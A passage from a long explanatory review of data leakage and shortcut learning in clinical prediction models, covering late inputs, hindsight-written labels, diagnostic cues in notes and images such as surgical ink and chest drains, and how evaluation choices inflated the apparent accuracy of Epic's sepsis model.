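| Were all inputs available when the model would be used? | 117 | 4 | 31 | 91 | 0 | 61 |
| Did staff assess the inputs without knowing the outcome? | 88 | 4 | 60 | 73 | 1 | 78 |
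| Did the definition of the outcome leave out the inputs? | 90 | 8 | 54 | 117 | 6 | 29 |
| Did whoever determined the outcome do so without knowing the inputs? | 63 | 10 | 79 | 106 | 6 | 40 |

The first row may undercount the models that used inputs that came too late, because many papers gave too little information to tell. It lists 4 of 152 models (3%) in the first review and none in the cancer review. If every unclear model also used such inputs, the shares would rise to 23% and 40%, respectively.

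Even these upper limits assume that every "yes" is correct, and the reviewers had to rely on how each paper described its inputs. If a paper lists "diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease" among its inputs, those entries could come from codes finalised after discharge, although a reader may reasonably assume that doctors knew about the conditions at the start of the stay. Ramadan and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by looking for one type of input, in a database whose documentation explains when coders assign it. This may partly explain why they found the fault in 40% of studies, although they also looked at a different set of papers.

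The kidney-disease review had even less information to work with. Using a newer version of the checklist, it rated the inputs of only one of 169 studies as a high risk. It rated the other 168 "unclear" because the papers said too little about details such as when the inputs were measured, whether they would be available, and how the researchers handled missing values. Citing only the figure of one in 169 would therefore be badly misleading. The review also cautions that its concerns about leakage don't mean that every study had it.

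A paper can name an input without saying what period it covers. Suppose a model for predicting death uses "lowest blood pressure". This could mean the lowest reading in the first 24 hours, which a model that runs at the end of the first day can use, or the lowest reading of the whole stay, which may come from the patient's last hour. The column could have the same name in either case, so a reviewer who has only the paper would have to answer "not reported". The code would usually show which readings the researchers had selected.

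Even with a model's code, it can be impossible to check whether the model used information from after the outcome if the source of the data is unknown. *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance* (Gibson, White and colleagues, 2026) examined two popular datasets, on stroke and diabetes, from Kaggle, a website for data competitions. It found 125 studies with prediction models built on these datasets, but no information on when, where, why or how the data were collected. Developers who use the stroke dataset therefore can't find out whether an input was recorded before the stroke, or how patients were classified as having had one.

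### Why there is no count of labels written with hindsight

Reviews contain less information about contaminated labels than about late inputs. The last row of the PROBAST table covers whether people determined the outcome without knowing the predictors. This question is meant to prevent review bias, as in the earlier example of the pathologist who has already seen the scan. In the review of all specialties, 79 of 152 models came from papers that didn't report what people knew, and for another 10 the answer was "no" or "probably no".

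The checklist's questions about the outcome cover whether the person who wrote the label had seen the data the model uses, but not whether that person knew what happened later. A reviewer who has to decide whether the appendicitis patient had sepsis on Tuesday might satisfy the checklist because they haven't seen the blood results that the model uses, but still know that she died on Saturday. Even complete reporting would therefore not have shown how many labels were written with hindsight.

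Blinding matters less when the outcome is objective, such as survival, because knowing the inputs would hardly change the label. In the cancer review, 22 of the 62 papers predicted an objective outcome, which is likely one reason that 106 of the 152 models received a "yes" or "probably yes" for blinding, compared with 63 in the review of all specialties.

Diagnoses leave more room for judgement, and papers often describe poorly how researchers established them. *Diagnostic Prediction Models for Primary Care* assessed 15 studies of models that help diagnose patients in general practice. The reviewers rated the risk of bias from the outcome as unclear in at least nine studies and high in at least two. An unclear rating may mean only that the paper left out a routine detail, so the labels in those nine studies could have been good. Checking them would require knowing who made each diagnosis,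 when, and how much of the patient's later record they had seen.

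## Notes and images that already contain the diagnosis

Reviewers could recognise total catheter time as a late input from its name alone, but notes and images are harder to check. A clinical note is a single input containing hundreds of words, and an X-ray shows whatever was on or in the patient when staff took it. If someone had made or suspected the diagnosis by then, the words or the image may reveal it. A model that relies on such a cue instead of the medical sign it is supposed to detect has learned a shortcut.

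Finding a cue in the data doesn't prove that a model uses it. As with other leaks, the best evidence comes from adding or removing the cue.

### How the answer gets into a note

The discharge summary is the most obvious source, because a doctor writes it at the end of the stay. Whether it is a fair input depends on when the prediction is made. *Making the Most Out of the Limited Context Length* (2023) compared how well different notes predict readmission. Discharge notes did better than nursing notes, and a hospital could properly use them to predict readmission, since doctors typically write them just before the patient leaves. They would be no use for a prediction on the first day. Nursing notes still gave an AUROC above 0.7, and the first ones of a stay predicted readmission about as well as the last. A model could therefore estimate the risk early, using notes from nurses who didn't yet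 know how the stay would end.

Late edits are harder to spot. Bernstorff, Vistisen and Enevoldsen (2024), in *Natural language processing for electronic health records in anaesthesiology*, warn that staff change text more often than laboratory results, so researchers need to know exactly how a hospital's software timestamps notes and how edits affect the timestamps. Suppose the appendicitis patient's doctor starts an admission note on Monday evening with "abdominal pain, cause unclear". On Tuesday, after seeing the scan, the doctor changes this to "appendicitis" and signs the note. If the database keeps only the time the doctor opened the note, a filter for Monday's entries will include Tuesday's diagnosis.

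Doctors often start a progress note by copying the previous day's and editing it, which can make an old diagnosis look new. If a doctor writes "septic shock" in Wednesday's note and copies it into Thursday's, a researcher who takes the label from Thursday's note will record septic shock as Thursday's outcome. A model given Wednesday's note can then appear to predict that outcome by finding the same two words.

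Notes also record what doctors suspect, often as a list of possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each. A model can score well by repeating the list. Bernstorff and colleagues point out that this repetition is of little use to the doctor who wrote the list but could help one seeing the patient for the first time. Some psychiatric records run to a thousand pages or more, and the relevant remark may be several years old.

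### Discharge plans written the day before

Two papers from the University of California, Irvine, try to remove one kind of cue, the phrases in which doctors say that a patient will soon go home. The papers are *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (Cho, Sutari and colleagues, 2026) and *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints*. Both use the same 1,956 elective spine operations and report the same main result, so they amount to one experiment.

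The model had to predict which patients would go home the day after surgery, and 438 did. Notes from the day of surgery often contained phrases such as "likely home POD1" (postoperative day 1) or the abbreviation "dc" for discharge. Such phrases pass a timestamp filter, as does the earlier example, "home tomorrow if stable".

The team's method has four steps:

1. Train BioClinicalBERT, a language model that has already learned from clinical text, on the unaltered notes.
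2. Apply SHAP, a technique that estimates how much each word raises or lowers a prediction, to the training notes.
3. Select words that are in the top 1% by this measure and also appear on a prepared list of discharge-related terms, such as "discharge", "dc", "home" and "tomorrow".
4. Blank out the selected words in the training notes and train an otherwise identical model on the result.

In the first model, words about discharge were consistently among those that contributed most to predictions that a patient would go home. The table compares the two models with a third that used only structured data, such as procedure codes, laboratory results and demographic details.

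| Model | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered notes | 0.88 | 61% | 68% | 0.093 |
| Cues blanked out in training | 0.85 | 66% | 57% | 0.071 |
| Structured data only | 0.95 | 69% | 62% | 0.042 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0, so lower is better. It depends partly on how well the model ranks patients and partly on calibration, meaning whether about 30% of the patients given a 30% chance of going home go home. Blanking out the cues made the ranking slightly worse but lowered the Brier score by about a quarter, so the improvement presumably came from better calibration.

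The test set included 88 next-day discharges. At these rates, the first model would find about 60 of them and raise 38 false alarms, while the second would find about 50 and raise 26. The second model predicts fewer discharges, which may suit a hospital worried about sending people home too early, but it would miss more chances to plan ahead.

The SHAP ranking and the retraining together make it likely that the first model relied on discharge plans, but they don't establish how much. The drop from 0.88 to 0.85 doesn't measure that reliance, because Cho and colleagues blanked out words only in the training notes, and the test notes still contained the planning phrases. Some hints also remained in the training notes, since in their example, "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled" loses only "tomorrow". They also didn't train a comparison model with the same number of random words blanked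 out, as they acknowledge, so part of the drop could come from having less text.

The choice of notes may have introduced another leak. For patients who went home the day after surgery, Cho and colleagues kept only notes from the day of surgery. For everyone else, their stated rule removes only notes written on or after the day before discharge, so a patient who stayed a week could have notes from several days after the operation. Any mention of the third day would then rule out a next-day discharge. This would be outcome-anchored sampling, and blanking out "discharge" and "home" would not remove it. Elsewhere, they describe the inputs as notes from the day of the operation. If that was true for every patient, this leak would not occur.

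*Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* also combined the notes with structured data and reported a more dramatic effect. When the cues were masked, the best combined model's AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.91 and its Brier score fell from 0.09 to 0.02, but it no longer predicted a next-day discharge for anyone at the usual 50% threshold. The paper interprets this as extreme caution caused by the masking.

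The published figures don't support that reading, because the two results can't describe the same mix of patients. In the first test, 70 of 313 patients (22%) went home the next day, so a model that predicts "stays" for everyone would be right for 78% of them. The second set of results gives 96%, which implies that only about 4% went home. The Brier score doesn't fit the first test's mix of patients either. Each patient who goes home after the model gave a discharge probability below 50% adds at least 0.25 to the total squared error, so missing all 70 would give a score of at least 0.056. If only about 4% went home, a model might predict no discharges at a 50% threshold even without masking.

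### Admission notes cut from discharge summaries

Researchers who want to predict outcomes from the first hours of a hospital stay need notes from those hours, and few are public. In *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration*, van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues (2021) made substitutes from the discharge summaries in MIMIC-III, the previous version of the MIMIC database. They kept only the sections that describe what staff know at admission, such as the chief complaint, the history of the present illness, earlier conditions, current medication and the physical examination. This produced 48,745 "admission notes" of about 400 words each.

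The team then trained language models to predict the patient's diagnoses, procedures, length of stay and death in hospital. Their main model had an AUROC of 0.84 for death and 0.73 for length of stay. A much simpler word-counting method reached 0.79 for death. Van Aken and colleagues took this as a sign that most notes contain clear hints of a higher risk. Many such hints are legitimate, such as a mention of advanced cancer in an admission note. But some of the supposed admission sections contained phrases such as "patient deceased", which the team had to filter out.

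Most of the diagnoses that the model had to predict were already named in the text. Some were chronic conditions such as diabetes, and others had been diagnosed before the patient reached intensive care, for instance in the emergency department. The AUROC was 0.87 for diagnoses mentioned in the text and 0.82 for the rest, so the model could do more than copy diagnoses from the text. The comparison doesn't show whether the named diagnoses were leaks, because a doctor could have known many of them at admission.

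Doctors who manually checked 20 randomly chosen cases found that the model didn't treat life-threatening measurements, such as a temperature above 105°F (40.6°C), as a reason to predict a higher risk of death. A model that reads words better than numbers is likely to depend heavily on how the treating doctor described the patient.

Another leak came from a language model's earlier training. DischargeBERT, a comparison model in van Aken and colleagues' study, had the highest AUROC for predicting death, at 0.845. Its developers had trained it on all of MIMIC-III's discharge summaries, including the complete summaries of the patients in the test set. Van Aken and colleagues marked its results as slightly advantaged for this reason. Training on clinical writing may also have helped more generally, so the score doesn't show how much the model gained from those patients' summaries.

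Deleting the later sections of a summary doesn't remove the writer's hindsight from the history. When the appendicitis patient's doctor summarises her stay after her death, the history may mention the pain that brought her in and the slight fever, but leave out a headache and a sore knee that turned out not to matter. Every sentence may be true of Monday, but the doctor knew the diagnosis when choosing which facts to include. A model that reads this history doesn't have to work out which of Monday's complaints were important. Filtering the text by date or for telltale words can't restore the omitted complaints.

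Tests of newer language models still use such text. *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark of clinical language tasks, includes 1,000 test cases from a dataset made by extracting admission details from MIMIC-III discharge summaries. The model has to sort patients into four groups by length of stay. *BRIDGE* describes the extracts as simulating a realistic prediction at admission. They leave out the later course of the illness, but they were written at discharge, and a doctor may well write a longer or more detailed history for a patient who stayed six weeks than for one who left after two days.

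Published case reports have the same weakness, probably to a greater degree, because their writers usually want readers to be able to reach the diagnosis. The report and its diagnosis may also have been in a language model's training data. A high score on such cases is evidence that the model can connect well-chosen findings to a disease. A doctor in an emergency department also has to decide which questions to ask and which findings to ignore, and the writer of a case report has already made these decisions.

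A fair measurement would test a model on the same cases twice, once with the finished account and once with the unedited record as it stood at the time of the decision. If the model did worse on the record, some of the difference could come from the record being longer and less orderly, with repetition and abbreviations that the finished account lacks. But doctors have to cope with those too, so the score on the record would be more relevant for a model meant to help them.

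### Ink on suspicious moles

Dermatologists often mark a suspicious mole with blue or purple ink before a biopsy. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested whether such marks affected a neural network already approved as a medical device in Europe. They photographed 130 moles (23 melanomas and 107 benign) before and after marking the skin. They also cropped the photographs to leave out the ink.

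| Images | Melanomas detected (of 23) | False alarms (of 107) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

Because the moles were the same, the ink must have caused the additional false alarms. The model did even better on the cropped images than on the ones without ink, so cropping probably also removed other misleading features in the surrounding skin.

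The AUROC understates the harm. It fell by less than 0.05, while the number of false alarms more than tripled. Ink raised the scores of benign moles and melanomas alike, so among the marked images most melanomas still ranked above most benign moles. But the alarm threshold stayed the same, and many benign moles now exceeded it. In a clinic where doctors mark only some moles, an inked benign mole could also rank above an unmarked melanoma. A test on uniformly marked images can't detect this problem.

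Winkler and colleagues suggested in their abstract that ink may have been more common around melanomas in the network's training images. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021) tested whether training data of that kind could produce the fault. It took public images, removed those showing benign moles with ink, and added 20 copies of each one showing a melanoma with ink. On Winkler's 130 moles, the resulting network had an AUROC of 0.990 without ink and 0.902 with it. When the training data were skewed in the same way for rulers, which doctors place beside a mole to show its size, the AUROC fell further, from 0.999 to 0.831.

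The same experiment also tested a way to reduce the network's reliance on ink. During training, a second component predicted from the network's internal representation whether an image contained ink, and the network was penalised when the prediction was correct. The best version raised the AUROC on inked images from 0.902 to 0.957 without lowering it on plain ones, but ink still reduced accuracy somewhat.

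In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) later found the same cue in a different kind of model, OpenFlamingo, which is openly available and takes both images and text. They searched its internal activity for visual features that made it more likely to call a mole malignant. Two of the strongest were named "tattoo" and "purpura", but the images that best matched them showed blue and purple ink.

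To check this, Janizek and colleagues drew coloured dots on artificial pictures of plain skin. The dots raised the predicted chance of malignancy for dark skin with or without worked examples in the prompt, but for light skin only without them. A developer who tests one prompt on one group of patients could therefore miss the shortcut.

*Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* kept photographs with surgical markings in its dataset. The researchers argued that the markings were probably less of a problem than in Winkler's study, because every lesion was a melanoma that needed removal and so ink could not separate cancers from benign moles. They also recognised that doctors might have outlined the thicker, more suspicious melanomas more often, in which case ink could still help to identify the invasive ones. They did not compare marked and unmarked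 images, so it is unclear whether the network used the ink.

### Chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung caused by air between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. If many of the X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" come from patients who already have a drain, a model can score well by detecting the tube. Those patients least need the model because their doctors have already found and treated the problem, whereas an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

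Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined the mistakes of a copy of CheXNet trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays. A radiologist noticed that many of the pneumothoraces the model missed had no chest drain, and then recorded which pneumothorax images in the test set had one. The model's AUROC was 0.94 for pneumothorax with a drain and 0.77 without. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found a smaller gap with another classifier.

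| Study | AUROC, all pneumothoraces | With a drain | Without a drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakden-Rayner and colleagues | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

These comparisons are weaker evidence than the ink experiment because they compare different patients. Doctors may be more likely to insert a drain when a pneumothorax is large, and a large one is easier to see. A model that made no use of drains might therefore do better on the patients who had them.

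The share of patients with drains is also uncertain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found drains in 80% of the pneumothorax cases in their test set. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) used crowd-sourced labels for 3,543 random pneumothorax cases from the same collection and reported drains in 49.5% of the men's cases and 42.8% of the women's.

Olesen and colleagues found stronger evidence that models use the drain. Their models gave higher pneumothorax scores when a drain was present, even in patients without a pneumothorax, and this held for both sexes and in two public datasets. The size of the pneumothorax can't explain higher scores in patients who didn't have one. The drain also accounted for much of the difference in accuracy between men and women, which was significant in an ordinary test set but not in one where equal shares of men and women had drains.

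Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020), in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, describe a model without this fault. It first located the lungs in each image and then examined small patches where a pneumothorax was most likely. They also trained it to recognise chest tubes, and it performed about equally well on images with and without them.

More recent experiments measured the harm from this cue and how much of it developers can undo. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, built training data in which 75% of patients with a pneumothorax had a drain and 75% of those without a pneumothorax had none. They then tested an ordinary neural network on 100 images, divided into two sets. In the first, all the images with a pneumothorax showed a drain and no others did, and the AUROC was 0.995. In the second, the pattern was reversed, and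 the AUROC fell to 0.23. Because this is far below 0.5, it means the network usually gave a healthy lung with a drain a higher score than a collapsed lung without one.

Kina and Petersen attribute this to the different prevalence of pneumothorax in images with and without a drain. If half of the training images show a pneumothorax, 75% of those with a drain do, compared with 25% of those without. A well-calibrated model that gets no information from the lungs should therefore predict 75% for the first group and 25% for the second. The odds are 3 to 1 and 1 to 3, a ninefold difference due entirely to the drain. After they corrected the scores in each group as if pneumothorax were equally common in both, the AUROC was 0.73 on both test sets.

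The network had therefore also learned something about collapsed lungs, but the drain's effect on its output had masked this. The correction works only if the hospital's system has data on whether each new image contains a drain. Classifiers built on large pretrained image models performed better overall, but Kina and Petersen found the shortcut in them too, so a developer can't avoid the problem just by starting from a more capable model.

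In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026), a clinician using an AI coding agent to develop a pneumothorax model warned the agent that drains might be a shortcut. The ChestX-ray14 images had no drain labels, so the agent trained a separate drain detector and used its output to balance the training data. It also penalised the model during training for retaining information about drains, much as the melanoma researchers had done with ink.

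The new model relied much less on drains than a model developed without this warning. Images with drains made up 19% of its false alarms, compared with 40% for the other model and the 16% that Zhao and colleagues would expect if drains played no role. Among patients without drains, the AUROC rose in all five groups of test images, including from 0.701 to 0.898 at a hospital in Nagoya, Japan, and from 0.817 to 0.861 on the public dataset SIIM-ACR. The agent also used general techniques for making models more robust, so some of the gains may not come from removing the shortcut.

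At its default threshold, the new model detected 68% of pneumothoraces in images without a drain and 55% in images with one. It was better at finding untreated cases, where an alert matters most, but still missed almost a third of them.

Models that explain their answers can rely on the same cue. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) describes one case in which a model reported a pneumothorax that wasn't there and, when asked for its evidence, cited a chest drain. This is only one case, and a model's explanation doesn't necessarily reflect how it reached its answer. But a radiologist who read that explanation would at least have known to reject it.

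Other medical devices may also serve as shortcuts, though the evidence is weaker. Olesen and colleagues examined a model for atelectasis, the loss of air from part of a lung. Among patients without atelectasis, heart-monitor cables were visible in 95% of the images sampled from the group on which the model did worst and 10% of those from the group on which it did best. Among patients with atelectasis, the figures were 50% and 99%. A model that treated cables as a sign of disease would produce this pattern, but the researchers didn't test this by adding or removing cables. Janizek and colleagues likewise found that a feature resembling wires influenced whether a model classified a chest X-ray as abnormal, but they didn't test this with altered images as they had for ink.

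### Labels taken from radiology reports

A program produced the labels in ChestX-ray14 by searching radiologists' reports for the names of diseases. This makes labeling a hundred thousand images practical, but each label records what the radiologist wrote, which may differ from what the image shows. The radiologist usually knows why the doctor ordered the X-ray and can often compare it with earlier ones. If yesterday's image showed a large pneumothorax and today's shows a drain and a barely visible rim of air, the radiologist may still write "small residual pneumothorax". The dataset then pairs the label "pneumothorax" with an image in which the drain is the clearest clue.

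Information from outside the image can therefore affect the label even when the radiologist is right. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* notes that its model didn't receive the reason for the examination, which made the task harder. A model trained to reproduce reports without that information can match them more closely by inferring it from whatever is visible, including tubes and wires.

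Radiology reports also omit findings. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest that radiologists often don't mention findings that seem unimportant for the patient, so labels based on clinical practice will be less accurate for minor conditions. Their example is MURA, a dataset of bone and joint X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". Among images in which a radiologist later identified a fracture, 92% had the label "abnormal", compared with 60% of those with worn joints. A model tested on MURA had an AUROC of 0.98 for images with metal implants and only 0.76 for worn joints. Worn joints are also harder to see than metal, so the poor labels probably explain only part of the difference.

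Labels based on the image avoid some of these problems. In SIIM-ACR, an image counts as positive if it comes with an outline of the pneumothorax, so the labeller had to show where the air was. This makes it harder to label a pneumothorax known only from the patient's history. But the drain is still visible, and a labeller who sees it may look harder for air beside it.

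## Sepsis alerts scored before and after clinicians act

A chest drain on an X-ray shows that doctors have already found the collapsed lung, and an order for a blood culture or antibiotics can likewise show that they already suspect sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals run a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour and alerts staff when the score is high. The alert is most useful before anyone has placed those orders. A model can perform well in an evaluation without ever alerting staff that early, because the orders help to determine the label and may also be among the inputs.

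### When sepsis begins

No test can confirm sepsis, so the diagnosis requires judgement, according to the *Hospital Toolkit for Adult Sepsis Surveillance* (2018) from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). To label many thousands of hospital stays, researchers replace that judgement with a rule a computer can apply to the finished record. Researchers usually use Sepsis-3. SEP-1 is a federal measure of how promptly hospitals treat sepsis. The CDC designed its own definition, the Adult Sepsis Event, for counting cases after the fact, not for managing individual patients.

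Suppose the appendicitis patient has a fever and a fast pulse at 09:00 on Wednesday. Her doctor orders a blood culture at 10:00 and antibiotics at 10:30, and blood results show organ damage at 13:00. The table gives the main criteria of each sepsis definition and the time zero she would be assigned under it, following *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026).

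| Definition | Evidence of infection | Evidence of organ damage | Time zero | For this patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Culture and antibiotics close together | SOFA score rises by 2 or more | First culture or antibiotic | 10:00 |
| SEP-1 | Documented suspicion and two signs of inflammation | At least one organ affected | Inflammation and organ damage both present | 13:00 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Culture and four days of antibiotics | Ventilator, drugs to raise blood pressure, or a sharp change in blood tests | Earliest of the culture, the antibiotics and the organ damage | 10:00 |

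The signs of inflammation are an abnormal temperature, a fast pulse, fast breathing and an abnormal white-cell count. *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes* explains that in the official version of SEP-1, time zero is when the patient meets the last criterion, and all the criteria must be met within six hours of each other.

Researchers who use the same definition of sepsis can still choose different onset times. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues, 2026) sets Sepsis-3 onset at the rise in SOFA score, which for this patient would be 13:00. An alert at noon would then be an hour early, but two hours late using Dutta and colleagues' onset time.

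Sepsis-3 and the Adult Sepsis Event don't count a patient as having sepsis if doctors never order a culture or antibiotics, however ill the patient is. If a model correctly warns of an infection that clinicians miss, researchers will therefore count the warning as a false alarm, even though these are the patients an alert could help most.

The Adult Sepsis Event label also depends on what happens in the days after time zero, including whether the patient dies. *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders* (2025), a study of MIMIC-IV patients, describes how people who died or left hospital before completing four days of antibiotics could still count as infected. For example, a patient with organ damage who has cultures taken and starts antibiotics on Monday gets the sepsis label if they die on Tuesday, but not if their doctors stop the antibiotics that day and keep them in hospital.

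Some labels combine doctors' orders with codes assigned after discharge. The model in *Improved Interpretability Without Performance Reduction in a Sepsis Prediction Risk Score* (2025) was trained on a version of Sepsis-3 in which discharge ICD codes establish the organ damage and the first culture or antibiotic order sets time zero. Whether a patient is labeled as having sepsis therefore depends partly on the coders, and the recorded onset depends on when doctors suspected infection.

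### What Epic's first model learned to predict

The best-studied example is a sepsis model from Epic Systems, which supplies record software to more than half of US hospitals. Version 1, now superseded but still in use at some hospitals, was a form of logistic regression that scored each patient from 0 to 100 using inputs that included antibiotics.

According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic trained its sepsis model on patients whose hospitals billed for sepsis and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers who tested the model, describes its target there as "sepsis that was recognized by clinicians at the time it was recognized by clinicians". A model with this target can score well by detecting that a doctor has just started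 treatment.

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Ötles and colleagues (2021) found an AUROC of 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. They built their sepsis label from the CDC's criteria and from diagnosis codes combined with signs of inflammation and organ damage. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). Of the 843 it caught, 660 had received timely antibiotics from clinicians anyway and only 183 had not.

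Singh thought Epic's analysis used a definition of little clinical value, but did not think the analysis was wrong. Dutta and colleagues recount that another hospital group later found an AUROC of 0.83 for version 1 when it took its sepsis labels from diagnosis codes. This result supports the view that the definition matters, but the patients also differed, so the definition may not explain the whole gap.

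### Predictions from before the first order

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested version 1 on 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital between 2018 and 2020. Sepsis, defined by either the CDC's criteria or those of SEP-1, occurred in 3,766 stays (4.9%). The researchers treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician might already suspect sepsis. Lactate often builds up in the blood in severe sepsis.

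In 3,193 of the septic stays (84.8%), at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The first order was most often for lactate. SEP-1 gives hospitals a reason to act early because it requires a lactate test, cultures and antibiotics within three hours of time zero, as *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management* describes.

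Kamran and colleagues then evaluated the model three times, each time leaving out more of the later predictions. They calculated sensitivity and positive predictive value at the hospital's own alert threshold, a score of 6.

| Predictions included | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
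| Only before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

Kamran and colleagues point out that the 0.87 has no clinical use because it includes predictions made after the patient already had sepsis. In the last row, the model ranks patients no better than guessing. About 5% of its alerts were correct, roughly what staff would achieve by picking patients at random, since 4.9% had sepsis.

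Removing only the predictions made after a blood-culture order lowered the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, but doing the same for fluid orders lowered it only to 0.61. A culture order is the clearer sign of suspected infection. The fluid order was also a weak test because fewer than 30% of the septic patients had one, typically at about the time they met the criteria. Cutting off the record there therefore removed few predictions.

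Some of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 would occur in any model, because less data is available for an earlier prediction. The median septic patient had 79 laboratory and medication orders on record when they met the criteria, but only 22 at the first sign of treatment. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple control model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, but none of the clinicians' current orders.

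| Model | Before the sepsis criteria | Before any of the four orders | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic, version 1 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Control without orders | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.09 |

The control model had no access to the orders but still lost 0.09, more than half of what Epic's model lost. The remaining 0.06 is a better, though still rough, estimate of how much version 1 depended on clinicians' actions. It may be too low because a nurse's assessment can also reflect worry about the patient, in which case the control model partly depended on suspicion too. It may be too high if the two models differed in some other way that made Epic's scores less reliable early in a stay.

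The researchers also grouped septic patients by how many orders they had on record when treatment began. In every group, Epic's model was less accurate on predictions made before treatment than on predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria, but the gap was smaller for patients with more orders. This suggests that a lack of early data caused some, but not all, of the drop.

### How the highest score can mislead

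Kamran and colleagues gave each patient the highest score the model produced in the period under study. This imitates an alert that goes off the first time a score crosses the threshold, but it also gives an advantage to whichever group of patients the model scores more often.

Suppose a model produces random numbers, scoring each septic patient 10 times and each other patient 20 times. If we take one patient from each group, any of their 30 scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the probability that the septic patient has the higher maximum is 10/30. The AUROC is therefore 0.33, although the model has no information about either patient. In general, with n scores for each septic patient and m for each other patient, the AUROC is n / (n + m).

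Successive scores for a real patient are usually similar, so the effect is much smaller in practice. But the periods in Michigan were very unequal. Half of the septic patients met the criteria within five hours of admission, and predictions from before the first order covered even less time. Patients with neither sepsis nor any of the four orders stayed in the comparison until discharge, and the median stay without sepsis was 86 hours. This imbalance probably explains why the AUROC was slightly below 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.48).

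The imbalance reverses when the researchers include every prediction up to discharge. Septic patients stayed for a median of 268 hours, about three times as long as the others, so they had more chances to receive a high score. The drop from 0.87 to 0.47 therefore probably overstates the effect of removing late predictions.

Do and colleagues trained a neural network on MIMIC-IV and tested it on held-out MIMIC-IV patients and on 40,132 intensive-care stays in Berlin. They first took each non-septic patient's highest score from the whole stay, up to seven days. They then paired each of these patients with a septic one and used only scores up to the hour when the septic patient's sepsis began. Matching the periods raised the AUROC by 0.08 in Berlin and 0.04 in MIMIC-IV, with no change to the model.

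Even if Kamran and colleagues' result were 0.08 too low, the corrected AUROC would be only 0.55. The correction could be larger, because the periods may have been more unequal in Michigan than in Berlin, and only a matched analysis of the Michigan data could settle this. Sensitivity doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on septic patients. Version 1 had flagged only 20% of them before a clinician placed one of the orders.

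The same choice affects other scoring methods differently. Do and colleagues also tested a single prediction made six hours before the onset of sepsis or, for patients without sepsis, six hours before their data ended. With this method, matching the periods lowered the AUROC in MIMIC-IV by 0.14. Patients about to leave intensive care are usually stable, so the unmatched test compared patients about to develop sepsis with patients who were nearly well. This is outcome-anchored sampling in the test data rather than the training data.

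Using each patient's highest score can also make a model look too good. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran version 2 of Epic's model silently on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. For patients with sepsis they took the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else the highest score of the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86. When they instead judged each hourly prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the average AUROC was 0.62, and false alarms per correct alert rose from 6 to 24.

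The imbalance could favour the model here because the data include emergency visits. Half of the stays without sepsis lasted less than 4.7 hours, so many of these patients had less time to set off a false alarm than a septic patient had to set off a correct one. But correcting this imbalance doesn't explain the whole difference between 0.86 and 0.62, because the hourly comparison also becomes harder in later hours. Patients with minor complaints are easy to tell apart from septic patients, and they drop out of the comparison when they go home, which leaves sicker patients to be compared with each other.

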